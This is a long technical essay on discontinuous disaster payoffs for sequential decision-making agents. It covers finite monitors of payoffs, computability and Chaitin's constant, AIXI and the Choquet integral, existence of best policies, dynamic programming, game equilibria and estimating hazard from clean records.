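Henzinger and colleagues also allow for approximate answers. They call a payoff *α-safe* if, whenever the payoff is below a value v, some prefix brings the upper bound below v + α. They call it *β-co-safe* if, whenever the payoff is above v, some prefix brings the lower bound above v − β. So α and β limit how far the upper and lower bounds can remain from the payoff in the limit. In the running example, α can be 0, but β must be at least 1,000, because the lower bounds converge to −900 along a history worth 100.

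They then prove that if a payoff is α-safe and β-co-safe, a monitor with finitely many states can track it with an error of at most δ, for any δ greater than α + β. The result covers payoffs that have finite values and are derived from values assigned to prefixes. Only finitely many prefixes have bounds at least δ apart, so the monitor can have a state for each of them. Once the history leaves this finite part of the tree, the monitor freezes its output.

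With the discounted penalty, both margins are 0, so the theorem provides a finite monitor for any positive error. For an error below 1, the monitor can freeze after 697 steps. With the fixed penalty, the theorem covers only errors above 1,000. This is useless here because all payoffs in the running example lie between −999 and 100, so a monitor that always outputs −450 is never off by more than 550.

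That doesn't make finite monitors useless for fixed penalties, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. Without earnings, two states are enough to get the payoff exactly right in the limit:

- "no disaster so far", with output 0;
- "disaster", with output −1,000.

With earnings, the monitor also has to count steps, but it can stop counting at 459, because any further earnings total less than 1. It needs 460 states for each of three cases, in which the agent is still proceeding, has stopped or has met the disaster. These 1,380 states give the final payoff to within 1 on every history.

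No monitor can guarantee an accurate estimate of the payoff while the agent is still proceeding. During that time, the bounds on the payoff are at least 1,000 apart, so any number the monitor outputs is at least 500 away from some possible payoff. Giving the monitor more states doesn't help, because the payoff still depends on future events.

The longer article by Boker and colleagues merges this paper with another one. It keeps the theory of safe payoffs and adds the results on continuity, but drops approximate monitoring, so the error bounds appear only in the shorter paper. It also adds procedures for checking payoffs written as a finite automaton with a number on each transition. If the payoff is the lowest number along the path, it is always safe. We can write the disaster payoff in this form by putting −1,000 on every disaster transition and 0 on the rest. For long-run averages, the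 check is much harder, and the article's procedure may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the automaton.

### Computable payoffs

A program *computes* a payoff if it can read any history step by step and, for any margin ε, eventually stop and print a number within ε of the payoff. As the first section explained, such a payoff must be continuous because the program has read only finitely many steps when it stops.

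The disaster payoff fails this test. Suppose a program tries to estimate, to within 100, the payoff of proceeding safely forever. It must stop after some finite number of steps and print a number between 0 and 200. If the disaster instead strikes at the next step, the program will already have printed the same number, but the payoff is below −900.

Continuity alone doesn't make a payoff computable. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2006) distinguishes two kinds of continuity for functions that assign 0 or 1 to an endless stream of numbers. A function is continuous if finitely many terms of each stream determine its value, and computably continuous if a program can also work out how many terms are enough. A payoff that assigns the same uncomputable number to every history is continuous, but no program can compute it.

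A program can still approximate the disaster payoff from above. It prints 100 after each safe step, and after a stop or a disaster it prints the exact payoff. Its numbers never fall below the payoff and they converge to it, but while the steps remain safe, the program cannot determine whether its current number is exact. Wyeth and Hutter call a function *upper semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from above, *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below, and *estimable* if both are possible. They abbreviate "lower semicomputable" to l.s.c., which many other authors use for "lower semicontinuous". A lower semicomputable function on histories is also lower semicontinuous, but a lower semicontinuous function may not be lower semicomputable.

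Some people want utility functions to be computable as a matter of principle. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against a view called "reductive utility", which includes this requirement. If a program has to compute the utility from the history step by step, the requirement rules out every fixed penalty for a disaster that always remains possible.

In an online discussion of alignment research, the commenter Frank_R disputed that computable utility functions are always continuous. Frank_R proposed a counterexample that used one rule for sequences that never contain the digit 2 and another for the rest. But a program can't confirm that a 2 never appears. If it stops after reading m digits of a sequence without a 2, it would give the same answer for a sequence with the same m digits followed by a 2. Frank_R later accepted the original claim.

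The claim does depend on the definition of "computable". It holds if a single program has to work for every history, reads the history one step at a time, and must stop. If we change either of the last two conditions, it can fail:

- **The program gets a description instead of the history.** Suppose every history consists of a finite beginning followed by a block that repeats forever, and the program receives the beginning and the block. It can search both for a disaster and calculate the payoff exactly, even though the payoff is discontinuous.
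- **The program may revise its answer forever.** The program that prints 100 until something happens then counts as computing the disaster payoff.

The usual definition of a computable function on the real numbers also requires continuity. As *the still-confusing revised slogan that all computable functions are continuous* explains, we must be able to make the output as accurate as we like by making the input accurate enough. Computers often round the numbers they store, which can turn a tiny nonzero number into 0. So a program that tests whether a number equals 0 can give the wrong answer, and may not compute the discontinuous function it seems to.

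### An expected payoff that no program can compute

An agent that maximises its expected payoff doesn't need to know the payoff of each history, so we could require only that the *expected* payoff be computable. With a fixed penalty, even the expected payoff can be uncomputable.

We choose a random program by flipping a fair coin each time the computer reads the program's next bit, which it does at most once per step. The disaster strikes at step n exactly when the program halts at step n. Nothing else happens, and the payoff is −1,000 if the disaster ever strikes and 0 otherwise.

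In principle, we can calculate the chance p_n that the disaster has struck by step n. The computer has used at most n coin flips by then, so we can try all 2^n sequences of flips and count those that make it halt within n steps. As n grows, p_n rises towards the probability that the disaster ever happens, which is the probability that a random program ever halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy.

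To see why, suppose we could. For any length k, we could then increase n until p_n is less than 2^−k below the total. A program of k bits or fewer has a probability of at least 2^−k, so if one were still running and halted later, it would add more than the amount left. Every program of k bits or fewer that is still running will therefore run forever. This would let us decide for every program whether it halts, which Turing proved is impossible.

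The expected payoff is −1,000 times the total probability of a disaster, so no program can compute it either. We can approximate it from above by calculating −1,000 × p_n for larger and larger n, but we never know how much further the approximation will fall. Observing n safe steps doesn't help, because the chance of a later disaster is then the total minus p_n, divided by 1 − p_n, and a program that could compute this could also compute the total.

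With the discounted penalty, the same random program causes no such problem. A disaster at step 688 or later lowers the payoff by less than 1, so we can ignore those steps and still get the expected payoff to within 1. The calculation would require checking up to 2^688 sequences of coin flips, so it is computable only in principle.

The example needs an unusual source of disasters as well as a discontinuous payoff. With a constant hazard, as in the running example, a simple formula gives the total probability, and the expected payoff is easy to compute. A fixed penalty allows an uncomputable expectation but doesn't force one. If a program can compute the probability of every prefix, the general position is as follows:

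| Payoff | A program can approximate the payoff | It can always approximate the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| discounted rewards and penalties | from both sides | from both sides |
| fixed penalty for a dated disaster | from above | from above |
| 1 if a button is ever pressed | from below | from below |
| −1,000 for infinitely many failures | from neither side | from neither side |

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

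So far, the probabilities have covered only endless histories. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Wyeth and Hutter generalise, must also handle hypotheses that break off. Its hypotheses are programs that predict observations, and some predict, say, the first 50 steps and then run forever without printing anything more. No algorithm can filter out all such programs in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than the probability of the prefix before them. Wyeth and Hutter call the difference the *semimeasure loss*.

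One interpretation is that the history really ends there, for example because the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the loss could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate expected payoffs with the *Choquet integral*, a form of expectation that doesn't require the probabilities to add up. For a non-negative payoff u, it is

> ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to ∞,

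where ν(u ≥ b) is the weight that the hypothesis gives to the set of histories with a payoff of at least b. A prefix at which predictions break off adds its lost probability to this weight only if all its continuations belong to the set.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the result is an ordinary expectation in which each broken-off prefix is valued by its worst continuation, that is, at the lower bound after that prefix. For bounded payoffs, this expectation is also the lowest expected payoff over all ways of spreading the lost probability across the continuations.

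Suppose the payoff is 1 if the disaster never happens and 0 if it does. For any b above 0 and up to 1, the payoff is at least b exactly when the history is safe, and it never exceeds 1. The integral is therefore ν(safe), the weight of the set of safe histories. A broken-off prefix adds to that weight only if all its continuations are safe. If the disaster is still possible after every safe prefix, no broken-off prefix adds any weight, and all the lost probability counts as disaster. In the running example, the only prefixes that can add weight are those in which the agent has already stopped without a disaster.

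Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to a hypothesis that predicts safe steps forever and 10% to one that predicts 50 safe steps and then makes no further predictions. Neither hypothesis predicts a disaster, but the value of the payoff is 0.9. With a fixed penalty of 1,000, the agent would behave as if it expected to lose 100, which is as much as it could earn by proceeding forever. That expected loss would be the same if the second hypothesis broke off after a million steps. With the discounted penalty, a break that late would hardly matter.

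An agent that uses the Choquet integral treats missing predictions as the worst case the payoff allows, so it guards against death only if the payoff includes an outcome as bad as death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent receives a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, depending on its action, and the reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t, starting from step 1. Choosing 2 carries a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the end means death, with zero reward from then on, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. Under the Choquet integral, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy, because no reward is below 1 and so the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step.

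Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance. They mention an alternative, normalisation, which drops the hypotheses that make no prediction and scales up the rest. In the 90% example, normalisation would raise the value from 0.9 to 1. For a fixed disaster penalty, the choice between pessimism and normalisation can matter as much as the evidence about the disaster.

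### Values computable from below

One advantage of the Choquet integral is that a program can sometimes approximate its value from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for any non-negative payoff that is continuous and lower semicomputable, if the probabilities are also lower semicomputable. The result covers the value of a given policy and that of the best policy.

The proof replaces the payoff with its lower bound after n steps. This bound depends on only finitely many prefixes, so a program can approximate its expected value from below. As n grows, the bound rises to the payoff, and its expected value rises with it.

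With a payoff of 1 for safety and 0 for disaster, the lower bound is 0 after every safe prefix from which the disaster is still possible. If the agent can never stop, the underestimate stays at 0 however large n gets, even when the true value is 0.9. No method can approximate the value from below in general. In the halting example, the value of this payoff is 1 minus Chaitin's constant, which we can approximate from above. If we could also approximate it from below, we could compute it, but it is uncomputable.

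The discounted penalty passes the test. We can add 999 to every payoff in the running example, which makes them all non-negative without changing the order of the policies. The payoff is then continuous and computable, so the theorem applies. No added constant would make the theorem apply to the fixed penalty.

A payoff doesn't always have to be continuous for us to approximate a policy's value. For example, a payoff of 1 if the agent ever presses a button, and 0 otherwise, is discontinuous, but its lower bound rises to 1 as soon as the agent presses the button. We can approximate the policy's value from below by adding up the probabilities of the prefixes that end with a first press.

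How we treat broken-off predictions also matters. Suppose we read them as death and give each finite history the discounted rewards received so far. If some rewards are negative, this total may be higher than the lower bound, because a dead agent receives no later penalties. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the value may then no longer be lower semicomputable, even though the payoff is continuous and computable.

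The practical gain from lower semicomputability is modest. Existing results on approximating AIXI require only a program whose estimates converge, from any direction. Wyeth and Hutter mention one use for the stronger property, in helping to show that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges to the full agent.

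## Checking that a best policy exists and that planning finds it

The best policy in the running example is to proceed for 230 steps and then stop. Proceeding at step t earns 0.99^t but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 0.1. The earnings fall from 0.1001 at step 229 to 0.0991 at step 230, so from step 230 on, the expected loss is greater than the earnings. This policy has an expected payoff of 66.7 and a 2.3% chance of disaster. If the agent never stopped, the disaster would eventually happen with probability 1, and the expected payoff would be about −901.

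The payoff has a best policy even though it is discontinuous, because it is upper semicontinuous. With finitely many actions and observations at each step, every bounded, upper semicontinuous payoff has a best policy in any environment.

### Why upper semicontinuity is enough

Fix an environment, and let V(π) be the expected payoff of a policy π. Let V_n(π) be the expected upper bound after n steps under π, which depends only on what π does in those n steps. We only need to consider deterministic policies, because the expected payoff of a random policy is an average of the expected payoffs of deterministic ones.

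1. The upper bounds fall to the payoff along every history, and the payoff is bounded. So V_n(π) falls to V(π) as n grows.
2. There are finitely many ways to act in the first n steps, so some policy π_n has the highest V_n. Call this highest value M_n. It can only fall as n grows, towards some limit M. No policy is worth more than M, because V(π) ≤ V_n(π) ≤ M_n for every n.
3. Infinitely many of the policies π_1, π_2, π_3, … make the same choice at the first step. Infinitely many of those also make the same choices at the second step, and so on. Following these shared choices gives a policy π\* whose first m steps match those of infinitely many π_n, for every m.
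4. Given m, pick a matching π_n with n ≥ m. Then V_m(π\*) = V_m(π_n) ≥ V_n(π_n) = M_n ≥ M. As m grows, V_m(π\*) falls to V(π\*), so π\* is worth at least M and no policy beats it.

Wyeth and Hutter state an existence result of this kind for their generalised AIXI, which they say holds because the set of histories is compact and the payoff is continuous. They present continuity as a requirement for a best policy to exist. The proof above uses only the upper half of continuity, so a dated disaster doesn't remove the best policy. Their 1 − 1/t example lacks the upper half and has no best policy, because acting one step later is always better.

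Upper semicontinuity isn't necessary, though. The payoff of 1 for ever pressing a button lacks it too, but pressing at once is a best policy. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, identify the pattern that separates these two cases. Their theorem covers games without chance events and Borel payoffs, a class that includes practically any payoff someone could write down. For a single agent, the pattern looks like this:

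- the agent can leave some history at later and later dates,
- each later departure is better than the one before, and
- never leaving is not better than all of them.

The 1 − 1/t payoff has this pattern. The button's payoff doesn't, because a later press is no better than an earlier one. If a payoff lacks the pattern, a best policy exists, even if we take away some of the agent's options. If it has the pattern, we can always take away options until none of the remaining policies is best.

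The proof also relies on there being finitely many actions. If an agent must name a positive number and then lose that amount, it has no best choice, because there is no smallest positive number. Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, gives a version in which the agent chooses such a loss at every step. It can keep its total loss as close to zero as it likes by starting small and halving the loss each time. But if it loses the same amount at every step, however small, its total loss is infinite.

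### Should every payoff be upper semicontinuous?

The essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposes this requirement and claims that it resolves the procrastination paradox, in the sense of a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky, but omits the proof.

The proof for the decision problem itself is short. Let B(h) be the best expected payoff the agent can achieve after a prefix h. At each step, a procrastinator picks an action that would be optimal if it acted perfectly afterwards. The expected value of B after n steps therefore equals the value of B at the start. B(h) is never above the upper bound on the payoff after h, and if the payoff is upper semicontinuous, these upper bounds converge to the payoff. So the procrastinator's expected payoff is as good as the best achievable at the start. The proof fails for the button because the upper bounds don't converge to the payoff of never pressing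 it.

In the discussion below the essay, its author applies the requirement to an AI system deciding whether to search for fast algorithms for a famously hard class of problems. With an upper semicontinuous payoff, the system only has to determine whether it could find such an algorithm within some finite time, not whether one exists at all, because a later discovery would come too late to justify the search.

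The requirement would also rule out some reasonable preferences. Someone may care whether humanity ever cures a disease but not when. That payoff has the same form as the button, and the sensible policy is obviously to start now. So upper semicontinuity seems a good default for someone writing a payoff, but it seems unlikely that all rational preferences must satisfy it.

### Planning with a cut-off

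The existence proof also describes a way to plan. Choose a cut-off n, replace the unknown future after n steps by its upper bound, and find the best policy for the finite problem that remains. In the running example, this means ignoring disasters from step n on while still counting the earnings. The results are:

| Cut-off | Calculated value | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | never stop |
| 100 | 89.4 | never stop |
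| 200 | 79.3 | never stop |
| 300 | 69.5 | never stop |
| 329 or more | 66.7 | stop at step 230 |

The calculated value is too high at first because the agent appears to collect all its earnings after the cut-off without risk. Both the value and the plan are correct for cut-offs of 329 or more.

A plan made with a shorter cut-off gives no useful guidance for the steps after the cut-off. With a cut-off of 300, the agent would get an expected 64.8 if it stopped at step 300, which is close to the best possible. If it followed the plan exactly and never stopped, it would get −901.

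Planning again at every step helps, but the agent may still stop too late. Suppose that at each step it counts only the risk of a disaster at that step. It then compares an expected loss of 0.1 with all its remaining earnings, and doesn't stop until step 688. Its expected payoff is 32.4, about half of what it could have had.

When the penalty isn't discounted, the payoff function alone doesn't determine how far ahead to look. Suppose the agent can stop only at step 0. If it proceeds, nothing can go wrong until step one million, when a coin toss decides whether the disaster strikes. Proceeding is worth about −400, so the agent should stop at once and get 0. But every cut-off up to a million steps gives proceeding a value of 100. The coin toss could come at any later step without changing the payoff function, so no cut-off is long enough for all environments. With the discounted penalty, the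 697-step cut-off calculated earlier gives the best value to within 1 in every environment.

If we know the hazard, we can calculate the error that a cut-off introduces, but this error depends on the policy. To keep the error below 1 for the policy of never stopping, we need a cut-off of 69,075 steps, because the chance of a disaster after the cut-off must fall below 1 in 1,000. A cut-off of only 329 steps was enough to find the best policy, because that policy stops early.

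A planner that cuts off its calculation at step n is safer using an upper bound on the payoff than ignoring later rewards. *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost* (Yu, 2014) gives a three-state example in which ignoring them fails. In terms of rewards, the agent can wait and receive 0, or take 1 now and receive −1 at the next step. Every policy is worth 0. But a planner that ignores rewards after step n will wait until step n, take the 1, and leave out the −1 that follows, so it calculates a value of 1 for every n. The upper bound on the payoff is 0 from the start, so a planner that uses it gets the right answer immediately.

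For a lower semicontinuous payoff, we can use the lower bound after n steps instead. The calculated value then rises towards the best value, and each plan achieves at least its calculated value. In the example with 1 − 1/t, a cut-off of 100 gives the plan of acting at step 100, which is worth 0.99. Longer cut-offs give better plans, but no plan is best.

### Positive and negative dynamic programming

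Dynamic programming works backwards from the cut-off. The value of each position is the highest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next position. *Value iteration* repeats this calculation, extending the cut-off by one step each time. Two theories from the 1960s cover problems with no discount factor: Blackwell's *positive* dynamic programming, in which no reward is negative, and Strauch's *negative* dynamic programming, in which no reward is positive.

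If rewards are never positive, later rewards can't raise the total, so the total so far is an upper bound on the payoff. This total converges to the payoff, which makes the payoff upper semicontinuous. A disaster without earnings is an example. If rewards are never negative, the total so far is a lower bound that converges to the payoff, so the payoff is lower semicontinuous, as in the button example.

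The names can be confusing because many authors count costs instead of rewards. Bertsekas does so, and Strauch's negative rewards become positive costs in his book. In terms of rewards, the main results for value iteration that starts from 0 are:

| | Rewards never positive (Strauch) | Rewards never negative (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated values | fall | rise |
| Do they converge to the best value? | yes, if action sets are finite or meet a compactness condition | yes, for any action sets |
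| Does a best policy exist? | yes, under the same condition | not always |

The claims in the right-hand column are easy to prove. The best value is the least upper bound of the calculated values over all policies and all cut-offs, and we can take it over policies or cut-offs first. With falling values, we would have to swap the order in which we take the highest value over policies and the lowest value over cut-offs, which can change the result. If there are finitely many actions, the argument in the existence proof shows that the swap is valid.

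Yu gives an example in which the swap fails. In effect, the agent names a whole number and loses 1 after roughly that many steps. The agent can't avoid the loss, but for any cut-off it can name a number large enough to delay the loss until after the cut-off. The calculated value is therefore 0 at every cut-off, and the error never shrinks.

An agent can also delay most of a loss until after the cut-off by keeping it small at first. In an example from Bertsekas, the agent incurs a loss at each step equal to its distance from a target, up to a total of 1. The distance doubles at each step, and the agent must also add a positive amount of its choice to it. Starting from a distance of 0, the agent can add so little that its loss before any given cut-off is negligible. The doubling eventually brings the total loss to 1, but value iteration still gives 0 however many steps it runs.

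*The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* (Maitra and Sudderth, 1990) shows how to repair value iteration in such cases, at least in theory. When the agent starts by naming a number, value iteration eventually finds the correct value of −1 for each number it could name. If we take the limit of these values and then do one more round, the start also gets the value −1, because every choice there has that value. Other problems need more rounds after this one, or more limits. Even with countably many states and actions, no fixed number of rounds is enough for all problems. A programmer can avoid the difficulty by restricting the agent to finitely many actions.

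For positive rewards, a compact action set doesn't guarantee a best policy. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, gives an example that we can simplify as follows. On each turn the agent chooses a number b from 0 to 1/2. It wins 2 with probability b and 1 with probability b², and either win ends the game. Otherwise it plays another turn. If it always chooses the same positive b, its expected winnings are

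> (2b + b²) / (b + b²) = (2 + b) / (1 + b).

This is 1.91 for b = 0.1 and 1.99 for b = 0.01. It approaches 2 as b falls toward 0, because a more patient agent has a better chance of winning the larger prize. But if the agent chooses b = 0 every time, the game never ends and the agent wins nothing.

Hordijk proves that a best policy exists if there are finitely many states, finitely many actions in each, and the expected total of the rewards' absolute values is finite under every policy. The rewards can be positive or negative, and some best policy chooses each action from the current state alone. A reward of 1 − 1/t doesn't meet these conditions because it depends on the date t, so each of infinitely many dates needs its own state.

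### Checking a policy one step at a time

We usually check one decision at a time instead of comparing whole policies. With either of the two common ways to do this, we can approve a bad policy.

A policy passes the **one-step-change check** if, after any prefix, we can't improve it by changing its action at a single step and following the original policy afterwards. In game theory, the one-shot deviation principle is the claim that every policy that passes this check is optimal.

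In the **best-value check**, we assume the agent acts perfectly after each action. The policy passes if none of its actions lowers the best value the agent could still achieve. The procrastinator used this check.

Bertsekas shows both errors in a problem with one state and two actions. In the disaster version, "stay" gives a reward of 0, and "trigger" gives a reward of −1 and ends the game. The policy "always trigger" is worth −1. Staying once before triggering is also worth −1, so "always trigger" passes the one-step-change check, and staying a thousand times first would be no better. Only "always stay" avoids the loss, and it differs from "always trigger" at infinitely many steps.

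In the delay version, leaving earns 1 instead of losing 1. The best value is 1, and waiting one step doesn't reduce it. "Always wait" therefore passes the best-value check, although it earns nothing. It would fail the one-step-change check, because leaving now earns 1 and continuing to wait earns 0.

| | Disaster type | Delay type |
|---|---|---|
| One-step-change check | can pass a bad policy | valid |
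| Best-value check | valid | can pass a bad policy |

Bertsekas proves the first valid entry for Strauch's model and the second for Blackwell's. More generally, the best-value check is valid for bounded, upper semicontinuous payoffs, by the argument about the procrastinator.

The one-step-change check is valid for bounded, lower semicontinuous payoffs. If a policy π passes it, following any other policy σ for one step and then π is no better than following π throughout. Repeating this argument shows that following σ for n steps and then π is also no better. This mixed policy is worth at least the expected lower bound after n steps of σ. Because the payoff is lower semicontinuous, these lower bounds rise to σ's payoff as n grows, so σ can't be better than π. The lower bounds don't rise this way in the disaster version of Bertsekas's problem, where the bound stays at −1 while the agent stays,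 although staying forever is worth 0.

In the running example, both checks work. Lower semicontinuity fails only at the history in which the agent proceeds forever without a disaster. That history has probability 0 because the hazard is constant, so the expected lower bounds still converge. The one-step-change check is unreliable when the agent has a real chance of avoiding the disaster forever without becoming permanently safe.

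Standard algorithms can also make these errors. *Policy iteration* starts with some policy and repeatedly replaces its actions with ones that look at least as good, assuming the old policy is followed afterwards. In the disaster version, it can stop at "always trigger", because staying once and then triggering is only as good as triggering now. In the delay version, a similar tie can make it switch from leaving to waiting, then switch back, and repeat this forever. Keeping the old action when there is a tie would prevent the endless switching, but it would also keep the algorithm stuck at "always trigger".

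Value iteration can go wrong if it starts from a bad guess. In the disaster version, the value v must satisfy v = max(v, −1), and every number from −1 up does. If value iteration starts at 0, it stays there, which is correct. If it starts at −1 or −5, it ends at −1, which is wrong. The correct value is the largest solution that isn't positive. In the delay version, the equation is v = max(v, 1), and the correct value is the smallest solution that isn't negative. Starting from 0 gives the right answer in both versions.

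When rewards can be positive or negative, we can use a two-part test from Hordijk. If the expected total of the absolute rewards is finite under every policy, a policy is best exactly when it is both *conserving* and *equalizing*. Conserving means it passes the best-value check. Equalizing means the expected best value still available at step n goes to 0 as n grows. "Always wait" is conserving but not equalizing, because a reward of 1 remains available forever. Proceeding for 230 steps and then stopping is also conserving, and it is equalizing because nothing is left to gain or lose after the agent stops.

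### Games with several players

With several players, each player's best policy depends on what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own policy. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* must also be a Nash equilibrium after every prefix, including prefixes the players never reach if they follow their policies. This excludes threats a player would not want to carry out. In the approximate versions of both, a player can gain at most some chosen ε > 0 by changing only their own policy.

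Le Roux and Pauly bring together new and earlier results for games in which players move in turn, see all previous moves and don't randomise. With finitely many players and finitely many choices at each step, the following equilibria always exist, where "no" means that at least one game has none:

| Payoffs | Approximate Nash | Nash | Approximate subgame-perfect | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
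| continuous | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| upper semicontinuous | yes | yes | yes | no |
| lower semicontinuous | yes | no | yes | no |
| Borel, bounded above | yes | no | no | no |

For continuous payoffs, Le Roux and Pauly first consider games decided by finitely many moves, which we can solve backwards from the last move. Any game with continuous payoffs is a limit of such games, and compactness ensures that the limit game also has an equilibrium. The result still holds if some moves are random.

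The Nash column includes one-player games, where an equilibrium is a best policy. Its entry for lower semicontinuous payoffs is "no" because a payoff like 1 − 1/t has no maximum. As mentioned in the first section, *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* proves that games with lower semicontinuous payoffs still have approximate subgame-perfect equilibria.

That paper also describes why approximate Nash equilibria exist in so many games. In Mertens and Neyman's construction, each player follows a policy that would be nearly optimal if all the others were trying to hurt that player. If anyone deviates, the others switch to hurting the deviator. This threat deters deviation, but carrying it out may also hurt the players who made it, so the resulting equilibrium may not be subgame-perfect.

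Le Roux and Pauly give an example with upper semicontinuous payoffs in which no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. In each round n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, player A can leave or stay, and if A stays, player B can leave or stay. The game ends when someone leaves.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves in round n | 2^−n | 2^−n |
| B leaves in round n | 0 | 2^−(n+2) |
| nobody ever leaves | 2 | 0 |

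A's payoff is the disaster type because A loses at least 1 if anyone ever leaves. B's payoff is continuous because the amounts B can get shrink to zero.

Suppose there were a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The players can't plan to stay forever after any prefix, because B would get 0 and could gain by leaving. So after every prefix, somebody must eventually leave. A then prefers to leave at once, because A earns less by leaving later and nothing if B leaves. Knowing this, B always stays, because leaving in round n gives B 2^−(n+2), half of the 2^−(n+1) B gets by waiting for A to leave in the next round. But if B always stays, A can get 2 by staying forever and so should not leave, which is a contradiction.

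The game does have a Nash equilibrium. B threatens to leave at every opportunity, so A leaves in round 0 and both get 1. But if A stayed, B would do better not to carry out the threat, because leaving immediately would earn B 1/4 and waiting for A to leave next would earn 1/2.

An approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium also exists. If the players disregard gains of up to 0.01, B has no reason to leave in round 5 or later, because leaving then would earn at most 1/128. Both players can therefore stay forever from round 5, and we can work backwards from there to solve the earlier rounds.

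This no longer works if B's rewards for leaving don't shrink. In another of Le Roux and Pauly's examples, we can set the payoffs to (1, 2) if A leaves, (0, 1) if B leaves and (2, 0) if nobody ever does, with A's payoff first. A still has a disaster-type payoff, but B now has a delay-type one, because leaving is always worth 1 to B. The same reasoning rules out a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and also an ε-approximate one for any ε below 1.

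## Estimating the chance of eventual disaster from a clean record

The plan to stop after 230 steps assumes the agent knows the hazard is 1 in 10,000. If the hazard were 3 in 10,000, the agent should stop after 120 steps, and if it were 1 in 100,000, after 459. In practice, someone has to estimate the hazard, often from a record with no disasters. A million safe steps can't rule out a disaster at the next step, but they can make it unlikely.

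Low probabilities can also partly substitute for continuity. Even with a fixed penalty, late disasters hardly affect the expected payoff if the remaining hazards add up to very little.

### Adding up the hazards

Suppose the agent always proceeds, and let h_t be the hazard at step t. The agent survives the first n steps with probability

> (1 − h_0) × (1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_(n−1)).

The chance of never meeting the disaster is the limit of this product as n grows. If every hazard is below 1, the limit is positive exactly when the sum h_0 + h_1 + h_2 + … is finite.

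To see why, suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the product is at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of the first n hazards. As s grows without limit, the product falls to 0.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then from some step N onward, the hazards add up to at most 1/2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so an agent that reaches step N has at most a 1/2 chance of a later disaster. Its chance of reaching step N is positive, because it is a product of finitely many factors, each of which is positive when every hazard is below 1. The chance of surviving forever is at least half of that, so it is also positive. If any step had a hazard of 1, disaster would be certain.

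The same reasoning limits the expected penalty. If the agent is safe after n steps, it can meet the disaster at a later step t only if it survives until then, so the chance of a disaster at step t is at most h_t. Therefore

> expected penalty still to come after n safe steps ≤ 1,000 × (h_n + h_(n+1) + h_(n+2) + …).

If the hazards have a finite sum, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows. Here are three hazards that all start at 1 in 10,000:

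| Hazard at step t | Sum | Survives 10,000 steps | Survives a million steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.0001 | infinite | 37% | less than 10^−43 | 0 |
| 1 / (10,000 + t) | infinite | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.0001, halving every 1,000 steps | 0.2 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

With the constant hazard, the expected penalty still to come is 1,000 however long the agent has been safe. In the last row, the first 1,000 steps add 0.1 to the sum, the next 1,000 add 0.05, and so on, for a total of 0.2. The chance of surviving forever is therefore about e^(−0.2), or 82%. The expected penalty still to come is at most 200 at the start, 6.25 after 5,000 safe steps, and 0.78 after 8,000.

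In the middle row, the hazard falls to zero, but so slowly that the disaster still happens eventually with probability 1. The hazard halves in the first 10,000 steps, then takes another 20,000 to halve again. Showing that a system gets safer over time therefore doesn't show that it has any chance of staying safe forever.

When the penalty is fixed, no cut-off is late enough for every environment (see the planning section). But if we know a ceiling on the hazard at each step that holds whatever the agent has done before, and the ceilings have a finite sum, then one cut-off works for all environments whose hazards stay within the ceilings. If the ceilings follow the last row of the table, a planner that ignores everything after 8,000 steps can calculate every policy's expected payoff to within 1. The payoff is still discontinuous, and the planner relies on an assumption about the world that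 may be wrong.

### The jump at zero hazard

With a constant hazard h, the agent survives n steps with probability (1 − h)^n. For any fixed n, a small enough change in h changes this probability only slightly. But the chance of surviving forever is 1 if h is zero and 0 if h is any positive number, even one in a trillion.

The expected payoff of never stopping therefore jumps too, from 100 at zero hazard to about −900 at any tiny positive hazard. Discounting the penalty removes the jump. The expected penalty is then 9.9 for a hazard of 1 in 10,000 and 0.1 for 1 in a million, and it approaches zero as the hazard does.

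We cannot determine from an estimate with a margin of error which side of the jump we are on, that is, whether the hazard is zero or positive. Every range of hazards that starts at zero also contains positive hazards, and more data narrows the range but never reduces it to the single value zero. A clean record therefore cannot prove that the hazard is zero, although a disaster would prove that it is positive.

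We can still estimate the chance of a disaster within a fixed number of steps. An error of δ in the hazard changes the chance of a disaster in the next N steps by at most N × δ. So we need to know the hazard more accurately when N is larger.

The jump matters for systems that nobody intends to switch off. If an agent can stop, the value of its best plan doesn't jump, because an agent with a tiny hazard can collect nearly all the earnings and then stop. For example, if the hazard is 1 in 100 million, the best plan is to stop after 1,146 steps, which is worth about 99.99, compared with 100 for never stopping at zero hazard.

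### What 10,000 clean steps tell us

Suppose a tester watches a system for 10,000 steps and sees no disaster. Assume the hazard h is the same at every step. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − h)^10,000, which falls to 5% when h is about 3 in 10,000. That value of h is called the 95% upper confidence limit. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

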